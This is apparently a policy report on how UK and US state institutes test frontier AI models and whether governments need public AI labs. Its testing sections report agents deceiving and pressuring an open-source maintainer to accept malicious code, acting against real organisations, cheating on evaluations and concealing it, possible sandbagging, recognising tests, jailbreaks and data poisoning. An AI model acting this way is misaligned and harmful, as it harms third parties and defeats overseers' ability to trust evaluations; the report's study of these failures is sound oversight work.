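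Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why this keeps happening. They describe how well one test item separates good models from better ones as

discriminating power = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

Here φ is a function that peaks when the item is about as hard as the best models can manage and falls as the item gets easier or harder. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the item leaks into training data or developers tune their models to it. A public test loses power both as models improve and as its items are exposed. Keeping a test private protects it from exposure, but Zero Energy still went from too hard for one OpenAI model to too easy for the next generation.

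They also argue that private firms will spend too little on good tests because everyone benefits from them and the firm that pays captures only part of the value. That is a good argument for public money. Their claim that each harder test costs disproportionately more to make is less secure, because they assume it in their formal model and the supporting evidence comes from micro1, a commercial platform for expert labour. But even if the cost per test stayed flat, AISI would have to replace its best tests about as often as companies replace their best models.

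### Testing safeguards

A dangerous ability matters less if the public cannot use it, so AISI also tests the companies' safeguards. Its testers try to get the model to help with something it should refuse, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a computer system, and assess its responses. They then tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix the problem and reports back.

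According to the New York Times profile, AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. The team took about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The safeguards are still useful because few people have a specialist team to work on the problem for six hours. The effort needed is also a useful measurement. If the next version takes six weeks to break, the company has made real progress, although a determined state could still spend six weeks on it.

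Some of this work also provides evidence about training methods. In October 2026 AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Without training a frontier system, AISI found that the removal was effective but that users could sometimes undo its effect with further training.

### An American evaluation

The American institute has published less, but it described its method clearly in one of its early evaluations. In December 2024, it and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. For the cyber part, NIST (2024) took tasks from Cybench, a public collection of puzzles from hacking competitions, gave the model the software it needed, and reviewed its transcripts. o1 solved 45% of the 40 tasks, while the best of the older comparison models solved 35%.

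That is a difference of only four tasks out of 40, but it is more convincing than it looks because o1 solved every task that any of the comparison models solved, and three more that none of them could. The main weakness was that the tasks were public, so a model's training data might have included some of the solutions.

The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skill. They didn't need Moonshot's permission to test the model because its weights are open.

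### Why a model acted as it did

An accident at AISI in July 2026 is the best evidence of how well outside testers can explain a model's behaviour. The institute ran cyber challenges 122 times on seven models, with open internet access and with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of these runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

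In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no harm outside the test, but admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about 21%. This figure is not a reliable guide to the rate elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Other agents misbehaved even with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

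The testers could read what the agents wrote as they worked, but still weren't sure whether Mythos 5 believed it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have decided that the developers it was deceiving there were part of the exercise.

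AISI can identify when this behaviour appears by rerunning the test with one change at a time, such as correcting the prompt or forbidding contact with outsiders. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI has a much harder time finding out which part of training produced the tendency. To do that, researchers would want to know what the developer had rewarded and to run the same test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their top models. Anthropic has that information, and planned its own assessment of the transcripts.

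The accident also led to a dispute about AISI's competence. The out-of-bounds activity began on 25 July, and the security team noticed it on 28 July only because general monitoring had flagged unusual traffic. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, said in Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also tests models for dangerous behaviour, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he too thought it needed purpose-built monitoring. Martin's criticism is hard to answer, and AISI has since promised monitoring that can block an agent during a run. But Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had similar failures that summer, so experience training models evidently doesn't prevent them.

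### Whether a model knows it is in a test

A test result is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment. Despite the testers' precautions, it identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. An agent that can do this may still behave as it normally would, but a tester who sees it behave well can't easily tell whether it would do the same outside the test.

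One worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. AISI tested whether sandbagging could be detected by staging a contest between two teams. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and the other tried ten methods to find them but could not do so reliably. Giving a model a little further training on a correct solution did consistently bring out hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made them look as if they had been. The method also requires permission to retrain the model, which is much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

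Cheating distorts scores in the other direction. Every model AISI checked for cheating sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the testing software. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its testers check transcripts by hand and know of no successful cheating in their published results.

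Asking the models about their cheating did not help much. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. AISI could not fully check the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it lacked complete access. OpenAI could fix that immediately by sharing the records. But determining whether written reasoning accurately describes what a model is doing is a research problem that the companies haven't solved either.

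### What the next model will be like

AISI also tracks the length of cyber task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the two estimates imply growth of

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times, or 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

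so a minister planning a year ahead would have got a very different forecast depending on the month she asked. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI could not measure by how much, since only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute warns that its curve is not a prediction.

Developers can't confidently predict their next model's abilities either, but they know what they are training, how much computing power they plan to use, and how unfinished versions are performing, usually well before an outside tester does. The improvement in Mythos Preview between April and May came from a newer version of the same model, and AISI learned of the improvement when Anthropic gave it access to that version.

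An institute can narrow this gap somewhat with small experiments. In 2025 AISI studied data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in training data, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. They trained models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, and found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed roughly constant as the models grew. AISI did not need a frontier system to learn this about training, but nobody can be sure that the result holds for models many times larger.

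Evaluating models also costs much less than building them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that building an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while a programme of evaluations needs millions of dollars' worth of computing a year.

### How testers get access

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It has research agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, praise its record but say this access has been under threat.

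The US government can also end AISI's access to a company's models. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, the order as written would have covered most of AISI's staff unless Washington made an exception. A British law could compel a company that does business in Britain to provide access, but it couldn't overrule an American export control.

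Britain has so far preferred to ask AI companies to cooperate rather than compel them. In October its government said it was examining stronger legal protections, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI is also to publish proposals for international standards.

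Participation is also voluntary for companies under the American executive order of 2 June 2026. MeriTalk reports that the order directs agencies to develop a framework under which companies can give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Thirty days is probably enough to measure what a model can do, since AISI published its first Mythos Preview results six days after the model's announcement. It is too short for a difficult investigation, since AISI's analysis of why Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project came out almost three months after the incident.

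The American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November, would make review compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, some of which AISI does not get. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, extendable by 30, and the company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment.

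If the government missed the deadline, however, the company could go ahead. This protects developers from an agency that fails to act, but it also means a shortage of testers could turn a compulsory review into a formality. The bill, like the others before this Congress, will lapse in January if it does not pass.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed, and Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company could see internal models and records that a test before release would miss. How much they learn will depend on what the company lets them open and publish, and METR's six days at OpenAI showed that such limits can be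 tight. The evaluators may also come from private organisations, and the government would then gain expertise only if they could share their findings with it.

### What the companies gain from testing

Critics of voluntary access say a company can withdraw it whenever the findings become inconvenient. The usual reply is that companies benefit too much to do so. AISI gives them skilled testing at public expense, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's safeguard-testing team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us".

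State testers can also draw on secret information about weapons and foreign threats, as AISI argued in 2024, and a company cannot easily buy that elsewhere. Gottheimer says private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. OpenAI has asked Washington to give the US institute more resources, which suggests that at least one company takes these benefits seriously.

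The reply is convincing for flaws that a company can fix before launch. It is weaker when a finding suggests that the company should delay the launch, because the company bears the cost of waiting while the benefit goes mostly to other people. In a recent example, AISI published the Zero Energy result two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. OpenAI answered that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. That may well be an adequate answer, but it was up to OpenAI to decide whether to delay the launch.

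Dependence on developers' goodwill could also affect what an institute is willing to say. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. There are good security reasons for that, and there is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to please a developer, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if it had.

A legal right of access would remove that worry but create a smaller one, because a company that must cooperate can still volunteer nothing, like the more secretive of Collins's laser scientists. A law can require a company to hand over records, such as the agents' messages that METR studied, but it is much harder to write a law that makes an engineer explain what those records mean.

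## The argument for a publicly funded frontier lab, and the objections

A government that can't make a company's engineers explain their records could instead employ engineers who have trained such systems themselves. Several authors have called for public labs since 2023, though none of them sets out this argument about expertise in full. Put together from their texts, it has five premises:

1. Governments have to make technical judgements about frontier systems.
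2. Some of the knowledge behind those judgements comes only from building such systems.
3. Governments cannot rely on private frontier labs to supply that knowledge.
4. A public lab could acquire it at an acceptable cost.
5. The knowledge would reach the officials who make the decisions.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and thought them independent, should put the chance that all five are true at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the argument fails, there may still be other good reasons to build a public lab.

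### Who has called for a public lab, and what for

Two of the proposals appeared a day apart in June 2023. In one, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), the former British prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague proposed a national laboratory with the placeholder name Sentinel. They make the clearest case that governments need the expertise, arguing that a government cannot regulate what it can neither understand nor predict. They also say the most about how officials would use that expertise. Sentinel was to become the "brain" of a British regulator and eventually of an international one.

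In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders write that the US government could license a company's model but would get no detailed insight into how the company had trained it. They estimate that the computing for one competitive training run costs upward of $100 million, which a government can afford.

In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Vanderbilt University law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal go further, arguing that the US government cannot do leading safety research unless public employees and independent researchers can build frontier models themselves. They also give the fullest account of why companies' interests may differ from the public's.

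Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, distrusts governments nearly as much as he distrusts companies. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he therefore proposes a network of non-profit labs in several democracies, funded mostly with public money but independent of the governments that provide it. Tan and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, care mainly about who gets to use AI. They argue that regulation can restrain companies but does little to give people without money access to a model.

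These authors want different things, and each aim calls for a different lab.

| Main aim | Argued by | The lab it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise for officials | Blair and Hague | Close to the regulator and near the frontier, with no need to offer a product |
| Independence from suppliers | Sitaraman and Pascal | Runs its own data centres and makes systems good enough for agencies to use every day |
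| Open science and public access | Schneier and Sanders; Tan and colleagues | Publishes its models and keeps them running for anyone, even if they are not the best |
| Safety research and defence against dangerous AI | Bengio | Several secretive labs, at least as advanced as any likely attacker |

Most of the texts have more than one aim. Blair and Hague also complained that British AI depended too heavily on American-owned Google DeepMind, and wanted Sentinel to do safety research. Some of the aims conflict. Bengio wants his labs to keep any capability advance secret so that nobody can use it to build something dangerous, while Tan and colleagues want public money to produce models that anyone can inspect and adapt.

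A public lab set up to build expertise in government would be unusual because its main purpose would be to develop skilled staff. It could delete every model it trained and still succeed, provided the staff who trained them stayed in public service and officials listened to them.

Blair's institute has since become more cautious about competing with the leaders. Its director of science and technology policy, Jakob Mökander, says in Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute* that Britain has a slim chance of matching America and China in developing AI and should aim to lead in using it. The institute's *AI isolationism “would be a mistake”* (2026) defines sovereignty as strategic agency rather than self-sufficiency. This weakens the case for a national lab as a replacement for foreign suppliers but hardly affects the case for expertise, since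 a country that buys all its AI abroad has even more need of people who can judge it.

### Leaving the judgement to others

Governments regulate many products that few officials could design. They can make the manufacturer pay for any harm, require it to carry insurance, and let the insurer work out how dangerous the product is. They can also require audits, as the White House accord of 2026 does. On this view, the state needs good laws and courts but can rely on others for engineering expertise.

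Liability works best when the harm is limited and the company can afford to pay for it. It works less well for a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the damage could exceed the developer's assets. An insurer also could not have decided for the Commerce Department in June 2026 whether Fable 5 was too dangerous for foreign users, and cannot decide for the Pentagon whether a model is reliable enough to help choose targets. Auditors reduce the technical work officials must do, but someone in government still has to tell a good audit from a bad one. Governments therefore need their own technical judgement, though a testing institute may be able to supply it.

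### What building teaches that testing does not

Schneier and Sanders offer no evidence that people who have built models are better at judging other people's models, and neither do Sitaraman and Pascal. Britain's AISI is a counterexample, since it tests leading models competently without having trained one.

The best reply is that a public lab could look for the causes of a model's behavior in its training. AISI could not trace Mythos 5's deception of real software developers to a part of the training because it had neither the training records nor earlier copies of the model. A public lab would have both for its own models. It could also train the same model twice with different rewards and see which version started to deceive people. Strictly, the result would apply only to the lab's model, but private labs use broadly similar methods, so officials would at least know what to ask Anthropic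 about.

Someone who has done such experiments may also be quicker to notice when a company's explanation doesn't make sense. The evidence on tacit knowledge suggests this, although it comes mostly from lasers, bombs and manufacturing firms. Building models probably improves some judgements, but the argument requires it to be the only way to make them, which nobody has shown. Advocates therefore also have to show that a lab would improve decisions more than spending the same money on more testers.

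### Whether a lab behind the frontier would be enough

Much of the cost of a public lab comes from trying to match the leading labs, so it matters whether the government could learn enough by training older kinds of model. Blair and Hague wanted Sentinel to stay close to the frontier to understand it, but to advance it only if safety improved too. Schneier and Sanders concede that a public model might be worse and improve more slowly, but think wider access would justify this.

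If a public lab were one year behind the frontier, its best system in December 2026 would resemble the leading models of December 2025. No model completed AISI's simulated takeover of a company network until April 2026, so the lab would have no model that could do it. Its engineers would know how to train a capable model but couldn't use their own to study the abilities that worry ministers most. A lab two years behind would have something like o1, one of the earliest reasoning models.

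Some of what engineers would miss at a public lab with fewer chips than the leading companies would matter little to a government. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta had an unexpected interruption roughly every three hours. If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days, and one on 100,000 chips about every half hour. Engineers used to the smaller run would struggle to keep the larger one going, but regulators rarely need to know how to do that.

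A more serious objection is that large models may behave in ways small ones do not. A public lab could partly address this by using open-weight models, the best of which are roughly four to ten months behind the leading models. It could practise pre-training on small models of its own, then run post-training experiments on the largest open-weight models, varying the rewards and saving copies during training. It would not learn how a company prepared its pre-training data, but it would get direct experience of post-training, to which Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress.

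Lagging behind companies does more damage to a public lab if its aim is discovery than if its aim is to train engineers. The newsletter Hyperdimensional reported in early 2024 that the top labs had already tried most of the ideas academics were testing, often on a larger scale. Repeating a company's unpublished experiment has little scientific value, but it may train an engineer nearly as well as a new experiment would, because the engineer still has to work out why early attempts failed.

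Hyperdimensional concluded that the government should give researchers computing power, and supported expanding NAIRR, the American pilot programme, at an estimated $2.6 billion over six years. Schneier and Sanders had already dismissed that plan as largely a benefit to Big Tech. The expansion would probably give more people experience of training models than a single lab could, but they would work mostly in universities, and the government would still have to recruit them.

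A publicly funded lab about a year behind the frontier could probably teach officials most of what they need to know about training models. It could not replace tests of the newest private models, so the government would also have to pay for a testing institute.

### Learning from the companies instead

Private labs already share some of what they know with AISI and METR. Blair and Hague acknowledged that many leading companies had behaved very responsibly, but doubted that this would last, because competition rewards companies that spend less time on safety.

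Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk, who withheld Starlink satellite service to stop a Ukrainian attack. They argue that a government should have an alternative if one supplier can obstruct its policy in a war. The example is a good argument for having a second source of satellite internet. It is weaker evidence of a gap in government knowledge, since a government can lose access to a service and still understand how it works.

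Distrust of companies is also a reason to try a cheaper remedy first, requiring them by law to report incidents such as the Medicare breach. A public lab could then add people able to check those reports.

Secondments might provide some of those people. Blair and Hague proposed year-long "tours of duty" in government for technical experts from industry, and asked private labs to take in senior officials in exchange. An engineer from the ministry who spent a year on a company's training team would probably learn more about current methods than she would at a public lab a year behind, and the state would pay only her salary. But the company would choose what she saw, might reasonably keep its most valuable secrets from her, and might want a friendly regulator in return. A government could start with secondments and build a lab only if they proved inadequate, though by then it would have lost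 several years.

### Lockwood's critique

*A critique of the call for public AI*, by the engineer Glenn Lockwood, is the most detailed attack on the idea that a government could build such a lab. It goes through Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line. The tone is angry, and Lockwood says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy, but he knows the hardware, having worked on government supercomputers before moving into AI infrastructure.

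Lockwood's main objection is that the "more affordable mission-driven staff" Sitaraman and Pascal expect does not exist in AI. He argues that a government that trains its own experts will lose them to companies unless it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and he doubts it can offer any of these. Matching industry salaries would mean paying some engineers more than the US president, who earns $400,000, and they would be working in an organisation that decides by consensus and has trouble removing poor performers.

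AISI's recruiting success shows that he overstates this. But its staff mainly test models, and Britain has not had to keep a team together through years of large training runs while companies tried to hire its members away. His objection is still strong against a lab that needs hundreds of experienced training engineers, but weaker against a smaller lab whose purpose is partly to train newcomers.

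Lockwood also thinks Sitaraman and Pascal misunderstand how government and industry already work together. They cite the delays and overspending in defence contracting as a warning. He prefers the example of the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which have built national supercomputers with private contractors for decades without owning the whole supply chain. A contractor called UT-Battelle, for example, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Much of the software behind AI is open source, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, and governments can help develop it. He attributes the delays in supercomputing mostly to the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind, which would be just as difficult for civil servants.

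History supports him more than Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge. They cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines, as proof that the state can innovate. In all three the government relied heavily on contractors, and in Warp Speed it mostly paid drug companies to develop and make their own vaccines. These successes show that a government can direct a large technical project, but not that it could build frontier AI without the companies that already build it.

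Lockwood calls the idea of training frontier models in parallel with industry "not tractable, full stop". He writes that it would be very expensive even for a government, and that safety researchers would still need the companies' cooperation because private models would stay proprietary. He challenges a government lab to train a trillion-parameter model to completion on one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, instead of running it for a few steps and publishing a paper.

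Then there are the interruptions that only governments suffer. Lockwood was working on a government project when Congress failed to pass a budget, and he was paid only because his employer, a contractor, covered his salary. In late 2025 the US government shut down for 43 days. If a cluster of 10,000 chips stood idle for that long, at an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the waste would come to

10,000 × 24 × 43 × $3 ≈ $31 million

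and the engineers might not wait for the government to reopen. Money that Congress commits several years ahead, or a contractor with reserves, would solve much of this, so it is an objection to a badly designed lab more than to every public lab.

Lockwood's historical argument is less convincing. He says governments have led where there was no profit to be made, as with the moon landings and nuclear weapons, whereas AI is already profitable. But a lab for expertise would exist to give officials independent advice, not to sell AI, and companies have little reason to provide such advice when it might hurt their sales. By his own reasoning, public money is most useful for this kind of work.

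Events have also tested some of his remarks. He asked when a major technology company had ever withheld a critical service over a political difference with the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a partial answer, since the company wanted to limit the use of its models, but the government was the one that then cut off the business. He also wrote that facilities for training frontier models were at least as secure as classified ones, because companies fear foreign spies too. Companies may well be good at keeping spies out, but OpenAI failed to contain its own agents when they attacked Hugging Face. AISI had a similar failure the same month, which hardly supports Sitaraman and Pascal's confidence that a government would contain a dangerous system better.

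Lockwood also rejects their claim that a public lab would be free of conflicts of interest, since politicians have donors and sometimes abuse their positions for profit. Much of the rest of his critique doesn't count against a lab, even if he is right, because it concerns their separate plan to regulate AI companies like railways or electricity suppliers. He disputes their view that the industry is an oligopoly, arguing that competition is fierce, and warns that developers could move abroad.

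### From the lab to the minister

A good public lab could still fail to improve any decisions. The best example is in Blair and Hague's own report. They complained that the Alan Turing Institute, a publicly supported centre for AI research that Britain already had, made little or no mention of large language models in its recent AI strategy, and that the government's advisers had also failed to notice the importance of these models until ChatGPT was in the headlines. They wanted to end the institute's AI work and give the money to Sentinel, but a new lab could become just as remote.

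Every remedy for this has a drawback. A lab inside a ministry is close to its minister, but the minister can suppress its findings or dismiss its director. An independent lab can speak more freely, but its researchers may prefer publishing papers to answering a civil servant's questions. This problem would be greatest for Bengio's labs, because he wants them independent of any government and dedicated solely to defending humanity against AI systems that escape control. They would work closely with security agencies, but helping a trade department write export rules would not be their job.

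An arm's-length lab might be no closer to ministers than a company is, since OpenAI's chief executive can get a meeting with a prime minister more easily than most professors can. But as a condition of funding, the government can require the lab to answer its questions and lend engineers to regulators. Those engineers would have no shares in the companies they examined. If the lab sells nothing, it also has less reason to slant its answers.

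American nuclear weapons laboratories show how scientists outside the civil service can get their views to the president. Contractors run the laboratories and employ the scientists, but the law requires the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to assess the state of the country's nuclear weapons every year. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense must pass the directors' reports to the president unaltered. Congress created this channel, and it could create a similar one for an AI testing institute without building a frontier lab.

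### Another competitor

Some people who accept these arguments still oppose a public lab because another developer could speed up the race to build powerful AI. A public lab would compete for scarce engineers and chips, and companies might shorten their safety tests to stay ahead of it. Rival governments could also take it for a military programme and start their own. Bengio worries that national or commercial interests could turn even a safety project into an arms race. He would forbid the labs he proposes to use AI for military or economic dominance, and have several democracies enforce the rule together.

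How much a public lab would add to the AI race depends on its aim. Sitaraman and Pascal want a "sprint" that would help America stay ahead of China, which would give a rival reason to respond. A lab a year behind would put little pressure on the leaders. Lockwood sees no danger of public AI crowding out private AI, because he thinks a lab that "complements" the companies will in practice compete with them badly. He means this as a criticism, but it is also a reason to worry less about a race.

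Deciding what to keep secret is harder. Less careful developers can use any discoveries the lab publishes, but if it hides them, other states may overestimate how far ahead it is. A lab meant to build government expertise could publish its safety findings and withhold methods that would mainly make models more capable, although some results improve both safety and capability.

### Power in the hands of the state

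A government with its own frontier system could use it to watch its citizens or weaken its opponents. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, counts the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three categories of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that American agencies have spied on civil rights leaders and collected citizens' data in bulk. They propose strict privacy rules and independent oversight for the lab, and argue that Congress, courts and journalists can hold it to account more easily than they can a company.

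The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this objection stronger. The company could say no to domestic surveillance, and it lost federal business but still had other customers. A public lab's only important customer would also be its employer. Its staff could resign, but a director who refused a lawful order could expect to lose his job. Legal limits would help only as long as the government obeyed them. For this reason, Bengio wants comparable labs in several countries, so that the others could restore the balance if one democracy failed.

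Governments can already buy frontier systems, and some companies will accept terms that Anthropic refused, so a modest public lab with older models would add little to the power a state can get by signing a contract. The danger is much greater if the public lab becomes the leader, or if the state takes over a leading company.

### A state that regulates its own lab

A government that builds AI systems may also regulate them too leniently. It might excuse its own lab from rules that bind private labs, or weaken the rules for everyone to protect a project it has paid for. Sentinel would have been especially exposed to this risk, because Blair and Hague wanted it to combine research and regulation unusually closely.

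The United States tried combining such roles in the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946. After Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, the AEC had to both encourage the new industry and regulate its safety. During the 1960s, according to the history page of its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), more and more critics called the AEC's rules too lax on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that the two jobs belonged in different agencies.

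President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a history by the official historians of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy, describes how the act split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. Both agencies began work on 19 January 1975. In 1977, the Energy Research and Development Administration became part of the new Department of Energy.

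The NRC (2014) credits the split with leading to credible oversight of the industry, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. But after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the presidential commission that investigated found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC.

The AEC's conflict was mainly about promoting other people's reactors. The government's own nuclear weapons plants are a closer parallel to a public AI lab, and their record is worse. After 1974 the Department of Energy continued to oversee most of the plants' safety itself. In 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, over suspected environmental crimes, and the contractor running it later pleaded guilty. Congress had created an outside safety board for such plants only the year before, and the board could recommend changes but not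 order them.

Splitting the AEC could have left the regulator without expertise, since most of the scientists stayed with the other agency. Congress therefore gave the NRC its own research office and required other agencies to do research for it when asked. From 1978 the NRC used a government test reactor in Idaho, with about a sixtieth of the power of a large commercial one, to study what happens when a reactor loses its coolant and to check the computer programs that predicted it. Similarly, a separate public lab could train small models at an AI regulator's request, and the regulator could apply the same rules to that lab as to OpenAI.

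## What publicly funded labs have built so far

Governments have funded large language models since at least 2022, but none of those models matched the best private systems of its day. Some projects tried to come close and fell short, and others did not try. For a government that mainly wants expertise, where the people who built the models went afterwards matters as much as how the models scored.

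### Three projects that aimed high

BLOOM began as an attempt to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept to itself. More than 1,000 researchers joined BigScience, a year-long collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. The French state supplied Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, through a grant of computing time worth an estimated €3 million. The project's paper, *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), reports a run of about three and a half months on 384 chips, or 1.08 million GPU-hours. The model has 176 billion parameters and learned from 366 billion tokens, so by the usual rule its training compute was

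6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Google's PaLM, released three months before BLOOM, used more than six times as much computing power in training. It scored 69% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports a score of 39% for BLOOM. GPT-3, which was two years older than BLOOM, scored 44%.

BLOOM's team was partly unlucky. In March 2022, the month its training began, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* showed that most developers were building models too large for their data. Its results imply about 20 tokens per parameter, and BLOOM was trained on two. The same compute could have trained a model of about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would probably have been better and certainly cheaper to run.

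The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, came closer to the leaders. Its Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The institute rented up to 4,096 chips at a time from Amazon. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) calls Falcon-180B one of the three best language models in the world, along with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. That was generous, since Falcon-180B scored about 70% on MMLU, level with the older GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 scored 86%. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 Falcon-H1 series has 34 billion parameters.

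Both projects trained people who soon left for companies. "Mistral 7B", the paper on the French company Mistral AI's first model, has 18 authors. Three of them had worked on BLOOM, including its lead author, Teven Le Scao. Julien Launay and Daniel Hesslow helped design BLOOM, worked on Falcon, and then co-founded the start-up Adaptive ML. Guilherme Penedo, who prepared Falcon's web data, moved to Hugging Face and built a public dataset there that a Swiss team later used. For French industrial policy, this is a very good return on €3 million. But BigScience had no permanent staff, so when it ended, the French government had no team of model builders to consult.

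The third project, AuroraGPT, had the largest machine. In 2023 Intel and Argonne National Laboratory, an American government laboratory near Chicago, announced plans for scientific models with up to a trillion parameters. The models would run on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, which has more than 60,000 Intel chips. The first AuroraGPT model had 7 billion parameters, and Argonne staff have described training it on 2 trillion tokens. That takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train BLOOM.

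Aurora has enough chips for a larger run, but it opened fully to researchers only in January 2025, and most AI software works better on Nvidia's chips than on Aurora's Intel chips. Public supercomputers also have many users, which makes it hard to reserve thousands of chips for the months that a large training run needs. Scientists at Oak Ridge faced the same limit with Frontier. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) shows that they could split a trillion-parameter model efficiently across 3,072 chips, but they ran it only long enough to measure the speed. Engineers learn from such work how to run a large model on an unusual machine, but not how to fix problems that arise weeks into training.

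### Apertus

Switzerland has the best-documented public model. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The centre supported the work with a grant of computing time on Alps, its supercomputer in Lugano, which has 10,752 Nvidia chips. The project's paper, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists 17 core team members, three leaders and 70 other contributors, including more than a dozen from the supercomputing centre.

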